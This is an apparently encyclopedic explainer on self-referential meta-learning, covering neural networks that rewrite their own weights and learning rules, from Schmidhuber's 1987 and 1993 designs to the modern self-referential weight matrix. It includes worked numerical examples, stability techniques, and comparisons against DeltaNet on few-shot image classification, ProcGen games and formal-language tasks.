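# Self-referential meta-learning: neural networks that change their own learning rules without a separate outer optimizer

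## Learning to learn, and why the levels have no natural end

Self-referential meta-learning uses neural networks that change their own weights, including the weights that determine how they make those changes. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means improving how a system learns as well as how it performs a task. It usually has two levels. A learner works on a task, and an outer optimizer, usually designed by people, adjusts the learner's settings or starting weights. Self-referential methods try to do without the outer optimizer. Researchers have pursued the idea since the late 1980s, at first mostly as theory, and by 2026 they had extended it to large language models.

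### Weights, gradients, mutants and loops

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, and its weights are the adjustable values that determine how. In the smallest possible case, a single weight w multiplies the input: at w = 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 2. Suppose the right output is 6. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

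new w = w − α · g

Here g is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to w) and α is the step size, or learning rate. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, g is −8. With α = 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.8, and the output rises from 2 to 3.6. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the error is zero. A large model updates billions of weights at once in the same way.

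Evolution can improve the weights without computing slopes. It makes several copies of the weights with random changes (mutation), scores each copy and keeps the best (selection). From w = 1 it might try 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6, then continue from 1.6 if it scores best.

*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) compares the weaknesses of random mutation and gradients in meta-learning. In a network with very many weights, a random mutation rarely points in a useful direction, and the improvement per step shrinks roughly as one over the number of weights. Gradients work well with many weights, but using them to improve a process that unfolds over time requires propagating them back through every step, and over long stretches they tend to explode or vanish. Because learning is itself a long process, an outer optimizer that relies on gradients can usually take only a short part of it into account.

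Meta-learning researchers distinguish between an inner loop, in which the learner adjusts to one task, and an outer loop, which adjusts the learner based on the results of the inner loops. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method from 2017, the inner loop takes a few gradient steps to learn a new task, and the outer loop changes the starting weights so that those steps are more effective. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two loops to language models and warns that the levels can interfere with each other until learning stops.

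Weights can also change at two speeds. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) call weights slow if only gradient descent changes them during training and they then stay fixed. Fast weights can change at every step of the input. For example, a network with slow weights could read "Anna is a doctor" and store the link from Anna to doctor in the fast weights of a second network, which could retrieve it when asked about Anna later.

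### The regress

If an outer optimizer improves the learner, what improves the outer optimizer?

The step size in the example above was a human choice, and a poor one makes learning slow or unstable. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, let a second round of gradient descent tune it during training. For plain gradient descent their rule needs only the two most recent gradients:

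new α = α + κ · (current gradient · previous gradient)

α grows if the two gradients point the same way, because the last step was too small, and shrinks if they point in opposite directions, because the last step overshot. In the one-weight example, the second gradient is −4.8, so the product of the two gradients is 38.4. Someone now has to choose κ, and with κ = 0.001 the step size rises from 0.1 to about 0.138. The second step then brings the output to 4.93, instead of 4.56 with the original step size.

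Chandra and colleagues tuned κ by gradient descent too, then the rate for tuning κ, and so on up a tower of optimizers. They tested the scheme on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small network and one pass through the data. A fixed step size of 0.01 gave 77.5% accuracy, and adding one level of tuning gave 88.4%. Taller towers depended less on the initial values people chose. Each extra level widened the range of workable values by roughly another factor of ten, until the benefit levelled off after five or six levels. The range widened only at the low end, since every tower did badly when the initial step size was above 100.

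So for a quantity like the step size, the regress can become nearly harmless in practice, but a person still chooses the top-level value, and every level uses a gradient-descent formula that no level can change. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2020) says that tuning such settings is not enough for "true" meta-learning. He requires the learning algorithm to be written in a language general enough for the code to modify itself in any computable way.

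Networks that change other networks run into the same problem. In the DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber published in 2021, a slow network computes several things from each input: a key k (what to look up), a value v (what the lookup should return), a learning rate β, and a query that reads out the answer. The fast weight matrix W then changes by the delta rule:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ kₜ

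The term v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁kₜ is what the matrix returned for that key before the change, and the outer product ⊗ turns two vectors into a grid of numbers the size of W. For example, if the matrix returns 2 for a key of length one, and the new value is 6 with β = 0.5, the updated matrix returns 4 for that key. People often say that the slow network programs the fast one, treating a network's weights as its program.

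After training, though, the slow network's own weights are fixed. It can store different things for different inputs, but it always computes keys, values and learning rates in the same way. Irie and colleagues therefore tried replacing the fast network with a DeltaNet. In the resulting DeltaDelta Net, a third network changes the slow network's weights while the system runs, so how the slow network generates fast weights can also depend on context.

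The third level hardly helped. The team trained the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between (lower is better). The DeltaNet and the DeltaDelta Net both scored 35.2 on the test set, and on the validation set the third level improved perplexity only from 34.1 to 34.0. Giving the fast network recurrent connections instead lowered test perplexity to 35.0, with the same number of parameters as the DeltaDelta Net. These preliminary results are weak evidence about what a third level could do elsewhere, because they come from a single generic task that may not reward changing how a model learns.

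The structural problem would remain even if the third level had helped a great deal. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that "such a hierarchy has no end", because the highest programmer still has a fixed weight matrix. A fourth network could change the third, but then the fourth would be fixed. Yom makes the same complaint about learned optimizers in general, that they replace the search for a good model with the search for a good learning rule, which invites another search one level up.

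The regress rules out a finite stack of levels in which every part can improve. This is not a contradiction, because nobody has to add another level, and at some height the next one may not be worth adding.

### Stopping, or folding the levels together

One response is to stop at a level that people design, as nearly all of machine learning does, with good results. According to *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022), the drawback is that human engineering moves up a level. Researchers no longer have to write the learning algorithm, but they do have to write the algorithm that finds it.

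Some recent work adds more levels of learning. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat a model and its training as a set of nested optimization problems, with the initial training of a language model as the outermost loop, and argue for designs with more levels. One of their components also learns to modify itself, so a system can combine added levels with self-modification. *High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (2025) adds a meta-meta-learner that learns which kind of meta-learning suits which family of tasks. Adding levels may well make a system more adaptable, but it leaves open how the top level's own learning rule would be learned.

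The other response is to combine the levels in one system. Irie and colleagues replace the hierarchy of programmers with a self-referential weight matrix, a single matrix that produces both the network's output and the changes to itself. They were reviving a design from the 1990s. In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (1993) pointed out that weight changes usually came only from a hard-wired algorithm. He proposed a network that could read and alter all of its own weights, and so contain a whole chain of meta-networks. A change to such a network can affect both its answers and how it makes its next change. The network needs no separate meta-level for this, although something still has to supply its initial weights.

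Yom agrees that such networks close the loop in theory, but judges that no experiment has yet achieved the full vision of a network that keeps rewriting its own learning algorithm as it learns new things. Irie and colleagues have trained smaller versions on image classification and video games.

The idea of folding goes back to Schmidhuber's diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987). He wrote that a system capable of meta-learning should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He wanted to go beyond the first meta-level, and the only way he saw to do so was to apply some initial strategies to themselves, in a system that could inspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts. One part of the thesis applied genetic programming, the evolution of computer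 programs, to itself. According to the abstract, the few experiments were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and the computers of the time were far too weak for the approach.

### Who proposes, who keeps, who judges

The same abstract contains a condition that is easy to read past. Besides strategies that act on themselves, Schmidhuber wrote, the system needs "some kind of evolutionary pressure" to organise itself in a way that makes sense in its environment. Feeding strategies back onto themselves produces changes. It does not settle which of them are worth having. "Does this system improve itself?" is therefore too coarse a question, and it helps to ask three narrower ones:

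- What proposes changes to the weights? This is the *update rule*.
- What decides whether to keep a changed network, copy it, run it longer or undo the change? This is the *acceptance rule*.
- What measured quantity does that decision, or an outer optimizer, rely on? This is the *score*: reward, error, accuracy or fitness. A score that the learning system itself cannot change is a *fixed target*.

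A program can propose changes to itself while a person does much of the judging and decides many of the changes to keep. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving heuristics as pieces of code that it could generate, modify and test, so even its strategies were open to change. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), following the criticism in the 1987 thesis, recounts that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed heuristics that led nowhere. The paper's definition of self-improvement likewise separates the procedure that produces a learning signal from the operator that commits a lasting change.

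| System | Update rule | Acceptance rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A formula that people chose | Keep every step | Error |
| Evolution | Random mutation | Keep the best copy | Measured fitness |
| Tower of optimizers (Chandra and colleagues) | The same kind of formula, with step sizes that adapt | Keep every step | Error |
| DeltaNet, while running | The delta rule, with keys, values and rates from the slow network | Keep every change until a later one overwrites it | None at this stage; training used prediction error |
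| EURISKO | Heuristics that can alter heuristics | Largely the user | Largely the user's judgement |

Keeping every step is also an acceptance rule, though a trivial one. It is reasonable for gradient descent, which uses the score to choose the direction of each step, but riskier when a network invents its own changes, because those changes may not be improvements.

A system may change its own update rule and leave the other two fixed. Schmidhuber's 1993 network could in principle alter any of its weights, including the ones that made the changes, but only performance evaluations from the environment determined what counted as useful. A learner that could rewrite its own error measure could set it to zero and learn nothing, which is a reason to keep the score outside its control.

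Kirsch and Schmidhuber go further in one respect, because their method, fitness-monotonic execution, never uses a designed formula to adjust the weights. The network makes all the changes itself, and an outside procedure gives more running time to the versions that earn more reward. They leave open whether that procedure is still a minimal meta-optimizer, since an optimizer normally determines how a solution changes and theirs only chooses among solutions that have changed themselves. Either way, the acceptance rule and the score remain outside the network, even though the update rule is now inside it.

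## How a network can read and rewrite its own weights

A network that changes all of its own weights needs a way to specify which ones to change. An ordinary network lacks this because it computes only activations, the temporary numbers that its units hold while it processes an input. Its weights belong to the connections between units, and only the training procedure can change them. Schmidhuber's 1993 network gives every weight an address. The self-referential weight matrix of 2022 (SRWM) changes many weights at once by linking keys to values.

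### An address for every weight

Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, one of three papers he published on the design in 1993, starts from a recurrent network, in which activations at one time step feed into the next. To this he adds:

- evaluation inputs, one per ordinary output, which carry the difference between the target and that output on the previous step (or zero if there was no target);
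- an address for every connection, in the form of a binary number;
- analysing units, whose activations spell out the address of a weight to read, and an input unit called val, which receives that weight's value one step later;
- modifying units, whose activations spell out the address of a weight to change, and an output unit called Δ, whose activation is the size of the change.

Reading and writing take one equation each:

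val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖²) · w(t), summed over all weights w

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here ana(t) and mod(t) are the patterns on the analysing and modifying units, and adr(w) is the address of weight w. The function g turns the squared distance between a pattern and an address into a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1 for an exact match and nearly zero for everything else, the sum in the first equation includes every weight in the network, but only one contributes significantly.

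Suppose four of the weights have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the values 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.3. If the analysing units hold (1, 0), val receives 2 on the next step. If the modifying units hold (0, 1) and Δ is 0.4, the second weight rises from −1 to −0.6 and the other three stay the same. Because g changes smoothly, gradient descent can calculate how a slightly different activation on an address unit would have altered the error. A lookup table could read and change the same weights, but its result would jump from one weight to another.

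The connections that lead into the analysing units, the modifying units and Δ also have addresses. By changing one of those weights, the network changes which weights it later reads or alters, and how much it alters them. A single network can therefore replace a chain of meta-networks.

Addresses are short because n connections need only about log₂ n binary digits. The address units add connections that need addresses too, but the digits can still number them all. For example, a minimal network with one ordinary input and one ordinary output needs nine analysing and nine modifying units. Together with Δ and the output, these make 20 units that receive connections. Those 20 units and three input units (the ordinary one, val and one evaluation input) all send connections, which makes 23 senders. The network therefore has 23 × 20 = 460 connections, and nine binary digits can number up to 512.

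Each input stays in place for several time steps, so the network can make a series of reads and writes before the next one arrives. Schmidhuber argues that, with enough steps and units, the network could run any computable procedure that turns weights and errors into weight changes. However, it cannot change the two equations above. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, counts them among the system's hard-wired parts and concedes that "there is no way of making everything adaptive".

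He admits two drawbacks. The first is that training takes a lot of memory and computation. Gradient descent chooses the starting weights, which requires tracking how every current weight depends on every starting weight. For n connections, this means storing n² numbers and updating them with on the order of n² log n operations per time step. (Two of the three papers leave out the square in their opening pages, but the derivations include it.) The minimal network above would need 211,600 such numbers, and a network with a million connections would need a trillion. However, the memory and the computation per step don't grow with the length of the input sequence.

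The second drawback is that there are many local minima, which are settings that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. Gradient descent can get stuck in them. Schmidhuber predicted the large number of minima from the complexity of the network's dynamics, but he ran no experiments. He called the work a "thought experiment" meant to show that such networks are possible, and left testing this and related designs for the future.

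He saw no evidence that brains modify themselves by fundamentally different methods, but he also knew of no evidence that they can address individual synapses. He wrote that people seem to affect their own synapses only indirectly, for instance by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate with each other. The modern matrix changes its own weights in a similar way.

### More weights than units

Schmidhuber saw that a network cannot change all its weights at once by giving each one its own unit, because every added unit brings several new connections, so the weights always outnumber the units. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, has a million weights. In theory, a single activation of unlimited precision could encode changes to all of them, but no real computer can store such a number.

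Kirsch and Schmidhuber observe that any network that updates all of its own variables must use some of them more than once (Observation 2.1). An ordinary layer has N activations that change over time and N² weights that do not, because nothing the network computes feeds back into them. To update the weights itself, the network must compute N² numbers from N, which is possible only if it uses the same activations in several calculations.

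A counting argument proves that a network that produces all its own variables must use some of them more than once if it combines any of them. In such a network, n variables, including both weights and activations, produce the next n, and each new variable depends on at least one old one. If each old variable could be used only once, there would be exactly one for each new variable. So if any new variable depends on two old ones, some old variable must be used twice. A network that never combined variables could avoid this reuse, but it could compute very little.

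The 1993 design meets the condition by comparing the same few address activations with the address of every weight. Kirsch and Schmidhuber list other possibilities, such as calculating each weight's change from its position in the network, or building the system from many small recurrent networks that share weights and exchange messages. They chose the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another:

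(2, −1, 0.5) ⊗ (1, 3) = rows (2, 6), (−1, −3) and (0.5, 1.5)

Five numbers determine six weight changes here. The saving is trivial in this example but much larger for the layer with a million weights, where 2,000 numbers are enough. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) notes that a network usually has too many weights for another network to output directly, and that the outer product avoids this problem by "generating two small vectors instead of one large matrix".

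Every row of an outer-product update is a multiple of the same pattern, (1, 3) in the example, so a single step cannot alter two weights in the same row independently. An arbitrary change to an N by N matrix can take as many as N outer products. The 1993 network can set any one weight precisely, but it has to change the weights one at a time.

### From two networks to one matrix

The modern SRWM grew out of the DeltaNet, in which a slow network changes the fast weights W of another. In full, each step of a DeltaNet consists of four equations:

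kₜ, vₜ, qₜ, βₜ = W_slow xₜ

v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

yₜ = Wₜ φ(qₜ)

In the first line, the slow weights produce the key, value, query and learning rate from the input x. The second and third lines are the delta rule, and the fourth uses the query to read the output y from the updated matrix. The sigmoid σ maps the learning rate to between 0 and 1. The activation function φ rescales keys and queries. A common choice is softmax, which makes all the numbers positive and add up to 1, so (2, 0) becomes (0.88, 0.12).

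Irie and Gershman show that the third line is a step of gradient descent on the error ½‖v − Wφ(k)‖², which is half the squared distance between the value and what the matrix returns for the key. The slow network thus generates a training example as it runs, with the key as the input and the value as the correct output, along with the step size β.

Earlier fast-weight networks added each new association to the matrix. If such a network stores 2 under a key and later stores 6 under the same key, it returns 8. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) replaced addition with the delta rule so that the network could remove an old value while writing a new one. They tested both rules on sequences of 40 associations that used 20 different keys, where the right answer was always the key's latest value. Networks using the additive rule failed,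 while those using the delta rule learned the task.

The delta rule also helped with real text, lowering test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 38.3 to 35.5 in a small model and from 33.0 to 31.5 in a medium one. Standard transformers of similar size still did better, at 34.1 and 29.6. When the fast weights accumulated without a reset, the additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the DeltaNet's was 29.4.

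Irie and colleagues then removed the slow network. In the SRWM, a single matrix W does both jobs:

yₜ, kₜ, qₜ, βₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(xₜ)

v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ)

vₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(qₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

The first line applies the matrix to the input to produce the output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The second looks up the value the matrix returns for the key. The third looks up the value it returns for the query, and this becomes the new value. The last line is the same delta rule as before, but it now changes the matrix that produced the key, both values and the learning rate.

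In an SRWM, the query fetches the value to write, rather than reading out the answer as it does in a DeltaNet. The matrix cannot produce that value in the first line, along with the key, because the update changes every row and so the value needs one number per row. If W has R rows, the first line yields exactly R numbers, and the output, key, query and learning rate already take up all of them. A second lookup gives another R. The team called k the modifier-key and q the analyser-query, after their 1993 counterparts.

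An SRWM therefore writes only values that it reads from its current weights. The difference vₜ − v̄ₜ equals Wₜ₋₁(φ(qₜ) − φ(kₜ)), so each step moves the matrix's output for the key towards its output for the query, and changes nothing if the two outputs are equal. A matrix of zeros would stay at zero, although the fast weights of a DeltaNet usually start there. The initial weights W₀ must therefore already encode a workable way to modify the weights, which *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) calls the "seed self-modification algorithm". The SRWM experiments used gradient descent to find it.

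Unlike the 1993 network, the SRWM has no evaluation inputs, so any feedback, such as the correct label for an image, has to arrive as part of the ordinary input x. It also differs in covering only part of the network. Irie and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with SRWM layers, while the weights in the other layers stayed fixed after training. They also split each SRWM layer into separate "heads". In one model, a layer with 256 inputs had 16 small matrices, each taking 16 of the inputs and rewriting only itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber came closer to a fully self-referential network by stacking three such layers and nothing else.

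### One update by hand

The smallest useful example has two inputs and one output, so the matrix has six rows of two weights each: one row for the output, two for the key, two for the query and one for the learning rate. Let φ be softmax, and let the input after activation be (0.5, 0.5).

Applying the matrix to the input gives an output of 2, a key of (2, 0), a query of (0, 2) and a learning rate of 0. Softmax turns the key into (0.88, 0.12) and the query into (0.12, 0.88), and the sigmoid turns the learning rate into 0.5. The two lookups and the update then go as follows:

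| Row | Old weights | Returned for the key (v̄) | Returned for the query (v) | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, 3) | 1.24 | 2.76 | (1.67, 3.09) |
| Key, first | (3, 1) | 2.76 | 1.24 | (2.33, 0.91) |
| Key, second | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Query, first | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Query, second | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Learning rate | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

For the output row, v − v̄ is 1.52. Half of that is 0.76, and multiplying by the activated key (0.88, 0.12) gives a change of (0.67, 0.09). The first key row changes by the opposite amount because its v and v̄ are swapped. The remaining rows return the same number for the key and the query, so they do not change.

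If the same input arrives again, the output is 2.38 instead of 2, a change that a DeltaNet could also have made. The activated key, which would have stayed the same in a DeltaNet, has also moved from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.83, 0.17), so the next write will put less of its change into the first column and more into the second.

With a single learning rate, the output row and the key row had to change by the same fraction of their v − v̄. In practice Irie and colleagues give each of the four parts of the matrix (output, key, query and learning rate) a rate of its own, which adds three rows. For the output part, for example, the update becomes:

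Wʸₜ = Wʸₜ₋₁ + σ(βʸₜ)(yᵠₜ − yᵏₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

where yᵠ and yᵏ are the output part's answers to the query and the key. The other three parts follow the same pattern.

Separate rates let the network change its answers quickly while barely changing how it updates its weights, or the reverse. If the rates in the example were 0.88 for the output part and 0.02 for the key part, the output on the same input would rise from 2 to 2.67, while the activated key would stay at about (0.88, 0.12). Because the matrix generates the rates itself, it can in principle set a different balance at every step, though in trained game-playing agents all four rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

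### Keeping the changes under control

Without a suitable activation function φ, the delta rule can make errors grow. In a matrix with a single weight w, the error for a key k is v − wk before the update, and the update multiplies it by 1 − βk². With β = 0.5 and k = 1, each write halves the error. With the same β and k = 3, the factor is −3.5, so each repetition of the same write overshoots and leaves an error three and a half times as large. In a full matrix, the factor is 1 − β‖φ(k)‖², where ‖φ(k)‖ is the length of the activated key.

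Schlag and colleagues found the same problem by comparing how much each update writes with how much it removes. For a key of (1, 1), the rule adds the new value to each column with a weight of 1 but subtracts old content with a total weight of 2. The two balance only if the numbers in the key sum to one, so the team divided each activated key by its sum. Their language models diverged without this step. Softmax also makes the numbers sum to one, and it keeps the length of the key at or below one, so the factor above stays between 0 and 1.

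Later work mostly changed how to rescale the keys. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) and *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) both pass each key through a smooth function called SiLU and then scale it to length one. Kirsch and Schmidhuber use tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1 but does not fix the key's sum or length. They also apply tanh to v and v̄ before subtracting, which prevents any weight from changing by more than 2 in one step.

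An SRWM can become unstable even when its key is well scaled. In a DeltaNet the value comes from outside the fast matrix, so repeated writes settle towards it, but in an SRWM the value comes from the matrix being changed, so the target can move away as the matrix approaches it. For example, with an activated key of (0.6, 0.4), a query of (1, 0) and a rate of 0.5, all of which softmax and the sigmoid allow, one update widens the gap between the two weights in any row by 4%. If the key and query stayed the same, the gap would be about 50 times as large after 100 steps. In practice the rows that produce the key and query also change, which makes the long-run behaviour hard to predict on paper. Irie and colleagues write that they were unsure at first whether the process would remain stable over whole episodes of a game, but in their experiments it did.

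In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into instability when they built an image-recognition network on the self-modifying design of Behrouz and colleagues. Their network has five memories that change as it scans an image. One stores content, and the others generate keys, values, learning rates and retention factors (how much of the old memory to keep). As in an SRWM, each memory generates its own target, so every update multiplies the memory by a matrix that depends on the current state of the system. If that matrix enlarges the memories, the enlarged memories then produce the next update, and the growth can compound.

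Their remedy limits the learning rate separately for the part of the update that carries over old content and the part that the network generates from its own targets. If α is the retention factor, the first part can stretch the memory by a factor of at most α and the second by less than 1 − α, so together they cannot enlarge it. The second limit is a soft cap, roughly (1 − α) divided by the distance between the key and the value. With α = 0.9 and a distance of 2, the cap is 0.05, which lowers a proposed rate of 0.01 to 0.009 and a proposed rate of 0.5 to 0.05.

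Peng and colleagues prove that the memories cannot grow under these limits, a guarantee that the SRWM lacks. In exchange, the network has less control over its own update rule. Its learning-rate memory can output any positive step size, but a formula it cannot change determines how much of the step takes effect. The weights that produce the queries are also set by ordinary training and stay fixed while the network processes an image.

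## How trained self-rewriting networks perform

After gradient descent sets its starting weights, an SRWM can learn new image classes from a handful of examples and play several video games. These results alone provide little evidence about self-reference, because a DeltaNet also changes weights while it runs, although a fixed slow network controls those changes. The most informative tests therefore compare the two designs, and ideally also include a network whose weights stay fixed while it runs.

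### New classes from a few examples

In five-way one-shot classification, a network sees one labelled image from each of five classes and then classifies a new image. Irie and colleagues tested their networks on classes that never appeared in training and assigned the five labels at random each time, so W₀ could not contain the answers. The SRWM model carries information from one image to the next only in its changed weights, so it had to learn the classes by rewriting itself.

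A small convolutional network, whose weights stayed fixed after training, reduced each image to a list of features. The SRWM layers then read the features and labels one image at a time. Gradient descent trained the whole model on millions of these exercises, adjusting W₀ so that the changes the layers made to their own weights led to a correct final answer.

The team used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, which has colour photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 20.

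| Model | Omniglot, one-shot | Mini-ImageNet, one-shot | Mini-ImageNet, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRWM | 97.4 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| DeltaNet | 97.2 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| LSTM (recurrent network with fixed weights) | 96.3 | 46.6 | 59.0 |
| SNAIL (similar to a transformer) | 99.1 | 45.1 | 55.2 |
| Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning | 98.7 | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| HyperTransformer (generates a network's weights from the examples) | 96.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |

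The SRWM and the DeltaNet tied on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, and the DeltaNet was slightly ahead with five examples per class. The SRWM had about a third fewer parameters (3.6 million against 5.5 million). On FC100, another set of photographs, the SRWM scored 44.5% and the DeltaNet 43.2%, while a specialised method with a larger vision network reached 56.1%. An early draft reported 57.1% for the SRWM on FC100, but the team later found a bug in how their code shuffled the test data.

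Differences of about one point mean little here. The published margins, 0.1 or 0.2 points for most of these results, describe variation between sets of test questions but not variation between training runs, which Irie and colleagues describe as typically high on these tasks. In many configurations, some runs never rose above chance.

Fast weights were not essential either, since the best runs of the LSTM, which has none, came within 2.4 points of the SRWM. However, the LSTM often failed to learn, and on Mini-ImageNet it needed twice as many training steps. The experiment shows that one self-modifying matrix can replace separate slow and fast networks, but it provides no evidence that self-reference improves the result.

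### A change of dataset midway

A network that can change how it learns should have a larger advantage when the task changes. To test this, Irie and colleagues fed their models a stream of Omniglot images and then switched to Mini-ImageNet without warning. The models classified each image as it arrived and received the correct label one step later.

After the switch, the SRWM classified 20.9% of the first images from each new class correctly, which is no better than guessing. It reached 46.0% on the second image of each class and 58.0% on the tenth. The DeltaNet scored 20.8%, 43.5% and 54.8% at the same three points. Over the whole Mini-ImageNet part, the SRWM scored 53.3% and the DeltaNet 50.4%. On Omniglot, before the switch, they had scored 92.3% and 92.2%.

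The switch between datasets can explain almost none of the SRWM's lead on Mini-ImageNet, so that lead is weak evidence that the SRWM adapts better to change. When the same models took the test in the reverse order, with Mini-ImageNet first, the SRWM led by 53.5% to 50.7%. That lead of 2.8 points is nearly the same as its 2.9-point lead when Mini-ImageNet came second. On Omniglot, the SRWM's lead did grow when that dataset came second, from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

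Self-reference may still help a single network handle two kinds of data, since the two designs performed about equally when each dataset had its own network. But the tests differed in other ways, such as when the labels arrived and how many examples each class had. Irie and colleagues don't report how much the results of this experiment varied between training runs, so the three-point lead could be partly due to chance.

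### Six games at once

The third experiment used ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, so researchers can test agents on levels they have never played. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six games at once, with 200 levels per game, for 300 million steps in total. They trained every design three times and tested each agent on three sets of 200 new levels. The table gives normalised scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

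| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| SRWM with self-modification removed | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| SRWM, changes reset every 50 steps | 28.5 (1.2) | 16.1 (2.2) |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
| SRWM | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |

On new levels, the SRWM scored 4.7 points more than the same network without self-modification. The DeltaNet, which has fast weights but a fixed programmer, achieved 3.3 points of that gain, or about 70%. The remaining 1.4 points are less than one standard deviation, and each average is based on nine test scores from only three training runs. On the training levels, the DeltaNet was slightly ahead. These results show fairly clearly that fast weights help, but any further benefit from self-reference could be chance.

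Nearly all the gain came from two games. In Bigfish, the SRWM scored 9.0 on new levels, against 4.7 without self-modification and 7.8 for the DeltaNet. In Starpilot, the scores were 54.6, 49.6 and 53.9, in the same order. Scores differed little in the other four games. An agent trained only on Bigfish scored 15.8 without self-modification, so self-modification recovered part of what the agents lost by training on six games at once.

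Resetting the agent's weights to W₀ every 50 steps lowered its scores to about the level of the network without self-modification, so the useful changes must build up over more than 50 steps of play. But resetting a DeltaNet might have lowered its scores similarly, so this result does not show whether the benefit comes from self-reference or from long-lasting fast weights.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of self-reference. Irie and colleagues replaced a DeltaNet's fixed slow weights with an SRWM, keeping the number of parameters similar. They trained both versions on four games in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Self-reference raised the score on training levels from 51.8 to 59.0, well beyond the standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.1. On new levels it raised the score only from 38.0 to 38.5, a gain much smaller than the standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.2.

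The SRWM also ran more slowly, processing about 1,700 steps per second in the six-game experiment, compared with 2,300 for the DeltaNet and 3,500 for the LSTM.

### Patterns that a DeltaNet cannot follow

Self-rewriting networks show their clearest advantage over a DeltaNet on much simpler tasks. In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tested whether networks could learn rules about strings of symbols. One task, parity, was to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Two others involved strings in which "aa" or "abab" repeats. The networks trained on short strings, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

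On parity, the DeltaNet got 97.3% of strings right at the lengths it had trained on, but only 11.8% of longer ones. It got none right in the other two tasks. The SRWM scored 100% on all three, including the longer strings.

A likely reason is that parity requires a stored value to flip each time a 1 arrives. In a DeltaNet layer, the same input always produces the same key, value and learning rate, so a run of 1s pushes the memory towards one fixed value. An SRWM computes all three from weights that have just changed, so the same input can have a different effect each time.

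Self-reference gives the SRWM this ability, which a plain DeltaNet lacks. But recurrence, a much older mechanism, works equally well on these tasks. The team also tested a DeltaNet that feeds its previous output back in as part of its next input, and both this model and an LSTM scored 100% on all three tasks.

### Training for speed and for memory

Gradient descent can also search for starting weights, W₀, that make the network learn faster or forget less. In *Accelerating Neural Self-Improvement via Bootstrapping*, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) tried to make W₀ encode a procedure for learning more from fewer examples. After an SRWM had read five labelled images from each of five classes, they saved its weights and let it read ten more per class. Both versions then classified the same new image, and an extra training objective pushed the earlier version's answer towards the later one's.

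This bootstrapped training raised five-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 60.6% to 63.3%. A similar set-up raised ten-shot accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3%. Longer sequences alone did not explain the gains, because models that saw the extra images without being trained to match the later answers scored only 60.1% on five-shot and 64.6% on ten-shot.

Models trained this way also did better when tested with a different number of examples than they had trained on. With one example per class, a model trained for ten-shot learning scored 44.0%, up from 38.7% but still below the 47.0% of the earlier SRWM tuned for one-shot learning.

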